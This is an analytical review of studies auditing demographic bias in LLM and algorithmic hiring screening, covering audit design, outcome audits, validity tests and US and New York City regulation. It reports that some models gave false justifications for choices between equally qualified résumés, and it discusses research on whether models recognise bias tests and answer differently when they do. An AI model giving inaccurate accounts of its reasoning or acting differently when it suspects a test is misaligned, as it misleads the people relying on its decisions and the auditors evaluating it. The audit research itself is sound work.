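Gao and colleagues describe their main result as a reversal across model generations, from favouring white names in 2023 to favouring Black names or neither group afterwards. Their data show that the one model from 2023, GPT-3.5, differs from the thirteen later ones. It is much less certain that its age is the reason, because other researchers have audited GPT-3.5 and reached different conclusions.

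| Study | Task given to GPT-3.5 | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answer yes or no about a short profile | White names ahead by 2.1 percentage points | Men ahead by 1.9 percentage points |
| Armstrong and colleagues, general rating | Score a résumé from 1 to 100 | White names ahead by 0.8 to 1.1 points | No significant difference |
| Armstrong and colleagues, hiring question | Score the likelihood of hiring from 1 to 100 | No significant difference | No significant difference overall |
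| Gaebler and colleagues | Summarise a real application, then rate it from 1 to 5 | Minority applicants moderately ahead | Women moderately ahead |

OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times, so these studies may not have used the same version. Armstrong and colleagues used one from November 2023, while Gao and colleagues list theirs under May. But Armstrong and colleagues got different results from a single version by changing the question, so the task must account for some of the variation.

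The missing summary in Gao and colleagues' test doesn't seem to be the cause, because GPT-3.5 still favoured women and minority applicants when Gaebler and colleagues left the summary out. The length of the application is a more plausible cause. Wilson and Caliskan found larger gaps between groups when they cut their résumés to a name and a job title, presumably because the name made up more of the text. Gao and colleagues' short profiles may have increased the influence of names in the same way, though that alone wouldn't explain why the gap changed direction.

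The other models that Gaebler and colleagues tested are stronger evidence against a reversal. They included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Mistral 7B, all from 2023. The models in the study rated women higher and generally rated minority applicants higher too. At least some models of GPT-3.5's generation therefore already had the preferences that Gao and colleagues found in later ones.

The later models don't show a steady trend either. Based on three models, Gao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's models moved from favouring white names to favouring Black names and then towards neutrality. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in their audit, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. Two Llama models that Meta released four months apart differ by almost 3 points. One is about nine times the size of the other, so size may matter as much as age.

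### Post-training and other possible causes

Most researchers who try to explain the preference for women and minority applicants point to post-training. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which teaches it the patterns in that text, including prejudiced ones. In post-training, they train it on examples of good and bad answers, partly to stop it from discriminating. This could overcorrect, and a model that has learned to avoid any appearance of prejudice against Black applicants might give them the benefit of the doubt more often than it does white applicants.

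Gaebler and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis but say the cause is unclear. Gao and colleagues say their results are consistent with it. They add that models with larger gaps in favour of Black names tend to have larger gaps in favour of women, as one would expect if both gaps had the same cause. This second piece of evidence is weak, because the correlation between the two gaps in their published results is only about 0.3 across thirteen models, and about −0.1 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest preference for women but no clear racial preference, while Llama 3.1 8B had the largest preference for Black names and a much smaller one for women.

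None of these audits compared the same model before and after post-training. Developers of some open-weight models publish both versions, so a researcher could submit the same paired applications to each. If the earlier version favoured white names and the later one favoured Black names, post-training would be the likely cause of the change. Karvonen and Marks edited models' activations and showed that something related to race influenced the decisions, but they couldn't determine which stage of training had introduced it.

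The six models in the Bocconi study marked women down in male-dominated jobs, which further complicates the hypothesis. If post-training simply taught models to favour women, recent models should favour them in every occupation. Post-training may have shifted the average without removing the stereotypes that a model learned from its original training text. This is also a conjecture, but a researcher could test it with the same before-and-after comparison, broken down by occupation.

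Embedding models give mixed evidence on whether post-training for conversation causes the preference for minority applicants. If it does, embedding models should lack that preference. Wilson and Caliskan's three models came from a version of Mistral 7B that had only learned to predict text, and were then trained mainly to match documents rather than answer questions. They favoured white names in the main experiment, but Black names when the researchers matched how common the names were. The Mistral models in Gaebler and colleagues' study, which do generate answers, showed smaller racial gaps than the other companies' models.

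These comparisons are inconclusive because the studies used different applications and names. An embedding model also does a different task from a chatbot, since it measures how similar two texts are rather than assessing whether someone is qualified. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the task, a researcher would have to run both kinds of model on the same résumés, with the same names and the same share of applicants selected.

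## How the design of an audit changes its verdict

An auditor can ask a model to score each application, answer yes or no, or rank several together. Two studies in 2026 examined whether this choice could explain some of the conflicts between earlier audits. Each gave the same models the same kind of material and varied the form of the question.

### Rating appeals alone and ranking them together

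*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models judge requests for charitable aid. Four of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also among the 14 models in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit.

Lukk studied about 1.3 million campaigns on the fundraising site GoFundMe and then wrote 75 short appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. Each appeal appeared under names from four racial or ethnic groups and both sexes, which made 600 versions. Lukk chose names that survey respondents had rated as about equally competent and hard-working, so that any gap between groups would be less likely to reflect those impressions.

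The models rated each appeal's priority from 1 to 5. They also ranked small sets of appeals and divided $10,000 among the claimants in each set. The table compares each group with white claimants. Positive numbers are advantages, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Names | Rated alone (points) | Ranked together (positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | no significant difference |
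| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to +0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

These gaps are small. A difference of 0.09 points would arise if one Black claimant in eleven scored a point higher, and a difference of 0.067 positions would arise if one Asian claimant in fifteen dropped a place. The direction clearly changed only for Asian names, because Black claimants lost their advantage in the rankings but did not fall behind, and the ranking interval for Hispanic claimants includes zero.

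Lukk argues that differences in format could explain why earlier audits disagreed. But format can't explain every disagreement, because Gaebler et al. and Armstrong et al. both had GPT-3.5 rate applicants one at a time, and their results for race pointed in opposite directions.

Lukk also varied how obvious the comparison was. A transparent set contained the same appeal under four names, while a disguised set contained four different appeals, each under a name from a different group. The table shows how Lukk rotated the names across the numbered appeals in the disguised sets.

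| Set | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
| B | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
| C | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
| D | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

Across the four sets, each group appears once with each appeal and once in each position on the list, so a moving story or a favourable position helps all the groups equally.

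When the models divided money within a transparent set, most gave everyone the same amount. The median model divided it equally in every transparent set that varied race, but in only 2% of the disguised ones. The average gap between white claimants and the other groups rose from $36 in the transparent sets to $121 in the disguised ones. Part of that increase may be due to chance. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, so random differences add to the average instead of cancelling out, and the amounts vary far more when the appeals differ.

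Names also mattered much less than the cause of the hardship. Claimants whose hardship had an outside cause received $469 more on average than those who had caused it themselves.

### The same comparison in hiring, lending and medicine

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch more closely. They took Lukk's 40 names and attached each one to 12 job applications, 12 credit files and 12 descriptions of emergency patients. Five models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 397B) rated the profiles, made yes-or-no decisions about them and ranked them in sets of four. Including additional checks, the study made 40,726 requests to the models.

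Before collecting any data, Vohra and Ravikiran decided that their main test would be whether the gap between Black and white names in hiring changed direction between rating and ranking. Fixing the test in advance prevents researchers from picking whichever comparison looks interesting afterward.

The gap did not change direction. The difference between the two formats was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that this interval is wide enough to include a reversal of the size Lukk reported. The choice of group was also a little odd, because Lukk had not found a ranking penalty for Black names.

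They planned 36 comparisons. For each combination of the three fields and three formats, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white names, and women's names with men's. None of the 36 gaps remained significant after they controlled the false discovery rate.

Some of the gaps came close to statistical significance. Models rated Black names 0.047 points higher than white names in hiring (0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 points higher in lending (0.016 to 0.074). Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in lending two or three times in a thousand tests, but with 36 comparisons, a result has to be rarer than about 1.4 in a thousand to count as significant. Both gaps were in the same direction as Lukk's and about half the size.

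Other hiring studies that varied the format also found no reversal. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, models tended to favour details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men whether they compared two résumés or scored each one separately. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found similar results after switching from a choice between two applicants to a rating of one.

### What the checks on the null result achieved

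An audit may find no gap because there is none or because the audit is too imprecise to detect one. To distinguish these possibilities, Vohra and Ravikiran inserted four known gaps, called planted disparities, into the triage rankings to see whether the analysis would find them.

| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
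| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis recovered the two larger gaps reliably. It estimated the smaller ones fairly well, but their intervals included zero, so an auditor who didn't know they had been planted could not have ruled out chance. The disputed effects are in this smaller range. Planting a disparity tests only the analysis, not whether the models inferred race from the names.

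Equivalence tests give better evidence that a gap is small than ordinary significance tests do. A significance test checks whether the gap differs from zero, and an imprecise study will often fail to show that it does. An equivalence test checks whether the gap is smaller than a margin the researcher has stated in advance. It succeeds only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside that margin, so an imprecise study fails it.

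Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings, from Lukk's results. For ratings in hiring, the 90% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.084 points. The data therefore rule out an advantage for Black names as large as Lukk's but are consistent with a smaller one. The rating results in lending and triage also rule out an advantage as large as Lukk's.

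The ranking test in hiring failed at first because the original 150 sets of applications could not rule out a gap of up to 0.174 positions. Vohra and Ravikiran then added 600 sets, and the combined data limited any penalty for Black names to 0.052 positions, which is inside the margin. They disclose that they decided to add data after seeing the first estimate. Researchers who keep adding data until a test succeeds can mislead themselves, but here a single large addition narrowed the interval and hardly moved its centre.

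This exclusion applies only to hiring. In lending and triage, the smallest ranking gaps the study could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, well above the margin. The exclusion also concerns Black names, whereas Lukk found a penalty for Asian names.

Passing an equivalence test is stronger evidence of similar treatment when the margin is narrower. Young and Matthews showed that every difference in their models' pain ratings was smaller than one point on a scale from 0 to 10, which is a wide margin. They could narrow it to a quarter of a point for 237 of 238 comparisons on cases written by clinicians, which is a much stronger result.

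Vohra and Ravikiran also created placebo sets of four different applications under names all associated with the same race and sex. They divided these names into pretend groups, so any gap between the groups had to be a false alarm.

Finally, they gave Lukk's original appeals to their own five models. Asian names were ranked 0.064 positions lower than white names, almost exactly Lukk's figure, and Black names were rated 0.193 points higher. Both intervals include zero, so this is weak support for Lukk's result. The reversal may be real but specific to charitable appeals, or to the way Lukk wrote them.

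### The advantage of coming first

In the disguised rankings, models placed the first-listed candidate 0.11 positions higher than they otherwise would have (0.03 to 0.18). This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest difference between groups was 0.049. The study's title is based partly on this comparison, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the true difference between the two effects could be zero.

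Each group appeared equally often in every position on the list, so the advantage of coming first did not distort the comparison of names. An employer's list is not balanced this way. If software sorts applicants by surname, those near the start of the alphabet always benefit, which can favor some ethnic groups because surnames are not spread evenly across them.

A résumé's label can affect a model's choice, as can its place in the list. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that had to pick the résumé matching a job from a list. One small model did well when the right résumé came first. Another model, trained on such lists, also did well in that case, largely because it preferred the label "A", which the first résumé always had.

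### Forced rankings and permission to tie

A model that has to rank four identical applications has no good reason to put any of them first. Lukk asked for a strict order and treated ties as invalid answers, but some models still tied the claimants in 6.8% of the transparent sets that varied race. Vohra and Ravikiran permitted ties, and the models they tested tied the claimants in every transparent set.

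Vohra and Ravikiran's recalculation of Lukk's data casts doubt on their own suggestion that forcing models to give an order may have produced part of Lukk's reversal. The penalty for Asian names was larger in disguised sets (0.075 positions), where the appeals differed and models almost never tried to tie them, than in transparent sets (0.050). Counting the invalid ties as equal treatment also barely changed Lukk's overall estimate.

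Lukk considers it possible that models that treat people equally in a transparent test are hiding their preferences, because the same models readily gave different amounts to claimants who differed only in the cause of their need. But the cause of someone's need, unlike a name, is a plausible reason to give more or less.

Vohra and Ravikiran made a fairer comparison by including sets in which the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models tied all of those too, so they may treat applications alike when the only difference is irrelevant, which is what an employer would want. A ranking test that produces only ties can't show how a model would treat applicants who also differ in other ways.

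### Whether models recognise the test

Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its own earlier request in a new session and asked what the request was for. In one version, the model chose from five options, including "a test of fairness or demographic bias". In the other, it answered in its own words. The table gives the share of answers that identified a fairness or bias test.

| What the request contained | Chosen from options | In the model's own words |
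|---|---|---|
| One application under names from four groups | 100% | 89% |
| One application with four hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Four different applications, names from four groups | 70% | 2% |
| Four different applications, names from one group (placebo) | 74% | 5% |
| A single application | 50% | 0% |

The models clearly recognised the transparent tests. For the disguised ones, their answers depended almost entirely on how they were asked. The placebo sets didn't compare racial groups, yet models called 74% of them fairness tests when that option was listed, because the option itself suggested the answer. Models also differed greatly. Given the options, Gemini 3.1 Pro called 96% of single applications fairness tests, compared with 10% for Claude Sonnet 5.

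These answers came after the decisions, in a separate session, so they don't show that a model suspected a test while it was ranking. The study also can't show that recognition caused the ties, because every set that models recognised reliably also contained identical applications, which is a sufficient reason to tie them.

An experiment on pronouns gives more direct evidence that test-like wording changes models' answers. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) gave six open-weight models descriptions of people with features such as long hair or a moustache, and measured how likely each model was to use "he", "she" or "they". Some prompts asked for the first word that came to mind, while others asked for a "gendered pronoun". The experiment also varied whether the prompt contained an explicit instruction.

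Gao and Kreiss measured the effect as half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". If these went from 60%, 30% and 10% to 30%, 30% and 40%, the shift would be 0.3. For most of the models, the average shift was about 0.5, where 1 is the maximum. Wording that resembled a gender-bias test made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. When Gao and Kreiss reworded two published bias tests to draw attention to gender, the bias scores changed and sometimes reversed.

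Gao and Kreiss don't conclude that the models knew about the test. Models learn from text that includes many published bias tests, so they may have learned which answers usually follow that kind of question. Asking for a gendered pronoun also changes the question slightly, so some of the shift may be unrelated to testing.

### A false gap of 0.32 standard deviations

Vohra and Ravikiran also reworded their instructions without mentioning race or changing what they asked for. One of the new versions seemed at first to have a large effect. Black names scored 0.42 points lower than white names on average, a gap of 0.32 standard deviations (interval 0.22 to 0.42). On its own, this result would have looked like strong evidence that a trivial change of wording makes models discriminate.

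The cause was how the researchers had distributed the names. In the main experiment, they had put every name on every application. In this smaller one, they saved requests by giving each application only some of the names, on a repeating schedule. Suppose a program deals 40 names in order to 12 applications, returning to the start of either list when it reaches the end. The first application gets names 1, 13, 25 and 37, then 9 and 21, and so on. Because 12 and 40 are both multiples of 4, that application receives only every fourth name. If the list of names also follows a regular pattern, some applications will get far more Black names than others.

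In this experiment, the Black names also happened to be on weaker applications. Under the original instructions, before anyone changed the wording, applications with Black names averaged 2.96 points and those with white names averaged 3.39.

| Instructions | Average for Black names | Average for white names |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, all names on all applications | 3.20 | 3.15 |
| New wording, uneven distribution | 3.01 | 3.43 |
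| Same new wording, even distribution | 3.23 | 3.17 |

When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the effect of the wording on the same applications, the gap shrank to −0.01 standard deviations (−0.07 to +0.06). A new run with an even distribution gave a gap of +0.01. The earlier result was false despite its narrow confidence interval, because such intervals account for chance, not for mistakes in the design. The corrected result does not contradict Gao and Kreiss, whose rewording drew attention to gender.

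### Identical CVs with different scores

The audits so far in this section sent requests directly to models, with the temperature set to zero wherever possible, but employers often buy a finished product instead. *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026 by the campaign group Privacy International, describes tests of two such products, Talenteria and Manatal. According to its *Technical Annex* (2026), the group opened free trial accounts, posted ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, and answered all the advertisements for each job with the same CV.

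Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 for the legal officer's CV and from 1.9 to 3.3 for the technologist's. Manatal gave eight of the ten technologist applications the same score, but its scores for identical copies of a CV written by ChatGPT included both 55% and 78%. In Talenteria's automated video interviews, the same scripted answers from the legal officer scored between 4.9 and 6.0.

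Talenteria (2026) acknowledged that AI scoring "may involve some variability" and pointed out that human reviewers also disagree about the same CV. The company now uses a newer model, so the exact figures may no longer apply. Manatal did not reply.

Privacy International did not vary race or sex, so its tests show instability, not discrimination. But if someone had put a woman's name on the copy that scored 5.5 and a man's on the copy that scored 7.23, only the man would have got an interview with a pass mark of 6.

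The products' decisions didn't always match their scores either. Privacy International told Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6. Talenteria rejected two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. An auditor who recorded only the scores would have missed this.

### The null result beside the fourteen-model audit

Vohra and Ravikiran found practically no callback gap in hiring, while Gao and colleagues found small but significant gaps in most of their models. The top row of the table gives the pooled result for Vohra and Ravikiran's five models, and the rows below give a selection of Gao and colleagues' results. Positive numbers favour Black names.

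| Model | Callback gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Five models pooled | −0.2 | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −2.12 | −2.43 to −1.82 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.14 | −0.21 to +0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.37 | +0.01 to +0.73 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.70 | +0.44 to +0.94 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +1.04 | +0.73 to +1.32 |
| GLM-5.1 | +1.60 | +1.29 to +1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.01 | +2.51 to +3.50 |

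The intervals for eight of the fourteen models don't overlap with the pooled interval. Different models can give different results, so most of this isn't a contradiction. But the results do conflict with the idea that recent models in general favour Black names by a point or more in yes-or-no decisions, whatever the applications and prompt.

Only Qwen3.5 397B took part in both audits. Vohra and Ravikiran's test included 12 job applications under 10 names from each racial group, so Qwen made 120 yes-or-no decisions per group. One changed verdict would move its gap by 0.8 points. A true gap of 1.04 points would amount to about one verdict, which is far too little to detect or exclude for Qwen alone.

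The five models together made 600 decisions per group, so the pooled gap of −0.2 points is also about one decision. The interval could be this narrow only if changing the name almost never changed the decision. In Gao and colleagues' audit, changing the name changed Qwen's decision in 5.6% of pairs. Most of the 12 applications were probably such clear acceptances or rejections that no name would change the decision. The pooled result is therefore precise for those applications but provides little evidence about borderline ones.

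The prompts and names may also have contributed. Gao and colleagues named the employer and the job, while Vohra and Ravikiran presented only "an application under review". Karvonen and Marks found that details about an employer can create gaps that a bare prompt doesn't show. Vohra and Ravikiran also borrowed names from Lukk that suggest similar competence across groups, whereas Gao and colleagues used more distinctive names that may not.

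The two studies' ratings agree more closely than their yes-or-no decisions. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, Qwen rated Black applicants 0.03 standard deviations higher than white ones (0.00 to 0.06). If applicants' ratings followed a bell curve and half of the applicants passed, that advantage would produce a callback gap of about 1.2 percentage points (0 to 2.4). Gao and colleagues measured a gap of 1.04 points.

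## Audits of real applicants' outcomes and the legal tests they use

An outcome audit uses real applicants, whereas all of those audits used invented ones. The auditor uses an employer's records to calculate the share of each group that the screening model advanced, then compares the shares. The auditor isn't comparing applications that differ only in the name, so the groups may also differ in experience, education and any other information the model uses.

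### The impact ratio and the significance test

US regulators have traditionally made this comparison in two steps. The first is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. The second step checks whether chance could explain the difference. If two groups have n₁ and n₂ applicants and selection rates s₁ and s₂, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined, then

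z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

The threshold for significance is again 1.96. The table shows both steps for the fifty warehouse applicants and for an invented employer with 10,000 applicants and a gap of 3 percentage points.

| | Men who advance | Women who advance | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse vacancy | 11 of 25 (44%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Large employer | 2,050 of 5,000 (41%) | 1,900 of 5,000 (38%) | 0.93 | 3.07 |

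The warehouse vacancy fails the four-fifths rule, but the sample is too small for this to mean much. If the model had advanced one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have been 0.9. Even if men and women each had a 38% chance of advancing, one sex's rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's in about half of samples this small.

The large employer passes the rule easily, although chance would produce a gap this big only about two times in a thousand. Another 150 women would have advanced if their rate had matched the men's.

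The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. A 3-point gap passes the four-fifths rule whenever the more successful group's rate is at least 15%. Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates differed by 3.2 points and fail with a ratio of 0.67, while those of Kline and colleagues differed by 2.1 points and pass with a ratio of 0.92. A lenient model that advances 91% of men can advance as few as 73% of women without breaking the rule. The small gaps that most audits of language models have found would therefore rarely count as adverse impact, even if they were certain.

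### Four million applications and one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applied both steps to the records of pymetrics, which supplied screening software to many large employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

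Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and trust. The software did not use a language model or read résumés. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5, about 58% of the total. The researchers treated the rest as rejected. They could not see what recruiters did with the recommendations, but a position attracted 2,404 applications on average, too many for anyone to read all of them.

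The first two columns of figures in the table combine all the positions. The other columns use the same records but are based on separate tests of each position, leaving out positions where too few applicants had stated their race.

| Group | Recommended, all positions combined | Impact ratio, all positions combined | Positions analysed | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
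|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |

When the positions are combined, every group passes the four-fifths rule, as pymetrics researchers had found earlier. But 136 of the 772 positions analysed for Black applicants had a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. About 82 remained after Bommasani and colleagues controlled the false discovery rate.

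Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, or 39,986. If the models had recommended Black applicants there at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. The figure for Asian applicants is higher, at 29,320, because many more of them applied.

The tenth of positions that failed the test received a quarter of the applications. One likely reason is that the test has more statistical power when a position has more applicants. With 30 Black and 120 white applicants, a gap has to reach about 20 percentage points to be significant, even before the correction, while a position with thousands of applicants can fail with a much smaller gap. Some of the small positions that passed may have had gaps as large as those in the positions that failed.

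### How pooling hides a gap

Two invented positions show how a vendor can pass overall while one of its models fails.

| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | 180 of 300 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Warehouse worker | 180 of 300 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Both combined | 360 of 600 (60%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 0.92 |

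The gap for the analyst's job is large and statistically significant (z = 3.5), but pooling the two jobs dilutes it, because three-quarters of the Black applicants applied for the other job, where there was no gap. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out, as they did for men and women in Kline and colleagues' experiment. Dilution probably explains more of the pymetrics result than cancellation does, because very few positions showed adverse impact against white applicants.

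Combining positions can also create a gap that exists in none of them. Suppose an employer accepts 80% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, regardless of race. If 300 of 400 white applicants choose the first job and 300 of 400 Black applicants choose the second, the combined acceptance rates are 65% and 35%, an impact ratio of 0.54.

The federal guidelines assess adverse impact job by job, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that auditors of a vendor should do the same. Grouping positions by occupation did not solve the problem, because only architecture and engineering still showed ratios below 0.8, for Black and Asian applicants, and that group contained no more than ten positions for either. Testing each job separately leaves fewer applicants per test, and some jobs will fail by chance, but correcting for multiple tests prevents many of the chance failures.

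### Missing data and repeated rejections

About 60% of the applicants had no recorded race. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for it, so the race data may be missing for whole positions as well as for individuals. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they have underestimated the total adverse impact, and they probably have undercounted the people affected. But the ratios could be wrong in either direction if applicants who stated their race did better or worse than those who did not.

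The applicants also came from around the world, and London was their most common city. The four-fifths rule has no legal force over jobs there, so the study's count of positions that failed the rule is not a count of possible violations of US law.

Swapping names could not have revealed these gaps, because the models were not given names. They scored applicants' gameplay, which differed between groups in ways that affected the scores. The gaps remained even though pymetrics tried to remove group differences from every model it built. The study shows that a system can have an adverse impact without any information about race, but not how often language models that read résumés have one.

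Because many employers used the same vendor, the researchers could also follow people across applications. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations, compared with the roughly 3% expected if rejections were independent and occurred at the average rate. Of those who applied to ten, 4% received none.

Part of the reason is that the software kept a person's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, and that 42 models served more than one employer. Applying more widely would still have helped. When pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant in the sample was recommended by at least 52 of them.

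Bommasani and colleagues contrast these results with an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications and found that repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if employers decided independently. The comparison is limited because Kline and colleagues deliberately made their applicants similar in quality. Real people differ, and someone who is poorly suited to one job may be poorly suited to the next. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of the real applicants' ability, so they could not tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

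### Whether the model picks better candidates

Swapping names tests for disparate treatment and comparing selection rates tests for adverse impact, but neither tests validity, which is whether the model's choices reflect how qualified applicants are for the job. A model that advanced every second application regardless of its contents would do well in both kinds of audit, because swapping names would change nothing and every group would have about the same selection rate, yet it would be useless for identifying qualified applicants.

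To measure validity, Castleman and colleagues needed pairs of résumés in which they knew which one was more qualified. They collected 186 job advertisements and used language models to separate the required qualifications from the preferred ones. The models then wrote a basic résumé that met only the requirements, a stronger version with one to three preferred qualifications added, and a weaker version with one to three requirements removed. The stronger résumé in each pair therefore had every qualification the weaker one had and at least one more.

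Nine models chose between the two résumés or declined to choose. The table shows how often seven of them picked the stronger résumé. The lower figure in each range is usually for résumés written by Claude and the higher figure for those written by Gemini.

| Model | One qualification differs | Three qualifications differ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
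| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

When two candidates differed in one qualification, Llama 3.3 70B chose the stronger one less than half the time, but 94% of its errors were refusals to choose. About two-thirds of Llama 3.1 8B's errors were choices of the weaker candidate, which is more harmful than refusing. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger and newer ones generally did better, so current models may score higher.

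The researchers also paired equally qualified candidates and added a sign of race and sex to each résumé, such as a name or an award from a professional association for a particular group. The correct response was to decline to choose. Most models picked someone in more than 10% of these pairs, generally more often when the sign was an award than when it was a name. Some of their justifications were false, such as "better formatting" when the two résumés had similar formatting.

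When the models had to choose, they selected white men least often overall, much as several name-swap audits had found. The gaps were smaller or reversed for a sales job that required German. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at identifying the stronger candidate but still selected equally qualified candidates from different groups at different rates. GPT-5's gaps were negligible.

High scores on this test are necessary but not sufficient. Real candidates rarely differ so neatly, since one may have more experience and the other a better degree. When the researchers used anonymised résumés posted on Reddit, the models picked the stronger candidate about 9 percentage points less often on average. The test also doesn't show whether the qualifications in a job advertisement predict good work. To find that out, an employer would have to track how well the people it hired performed, and it still wouldn't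 know how those it rejected would have done.

### Federal policy on disparate impact

An employer can also use validity in court to defend a practice that has an adverse impact. In 2026 the federal government argued for making that defence much easier.

In its June opinion against the EEOC's guidelines, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) argues that an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps to serve a valid business purpose. According to the office, someone who challenges the practice must prove that it directly caused the unequal outcomes and identify an equally effective alternative that would produce less inequality.

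In the pymetrics study, Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well, even though they had millions of records and the vendor's cooperation. An applicant who has only a rejection email would find this much harder to determine.

The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion does not have the force of law. But the EEOC had already decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected, citing the growing use of AI tools that can be biased.

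The EEOC proposes to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reports that the agency's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The agency says in its summary that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Without the guidelines, an auditor could still calculate an impact ratio, but employers would have less reason to ask for one.

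In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring employers to file reports on the race and sex of their workforces. The reports count employees, not applicants, so they can't replace an outcome audit, but regulators have used them to find companies that employ few people from a particular group. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended collecting more data about hiring.

### New York City's bias audits

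New York City's Local Law 144 has required outcome audits since July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, an employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice. An independent auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. An employer that breaks the law risks a penalty of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

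These rules require employers to have an audit done and publish it. They set no minimum impact ratio, although other laws against discrimination still apply to an employer whose tool does badly.

Many employers can argue that the law does not cover them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says that a tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A recruiter who treats a language model's score as one factor among several equal ones may therefore need no audit. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, highlights their discretion in deciding whether it applies to them. If a company has posted no audit, an outsider can't tell whether it is breaking the law or has decided that the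 law doesn't cover its software.

Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff also called the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

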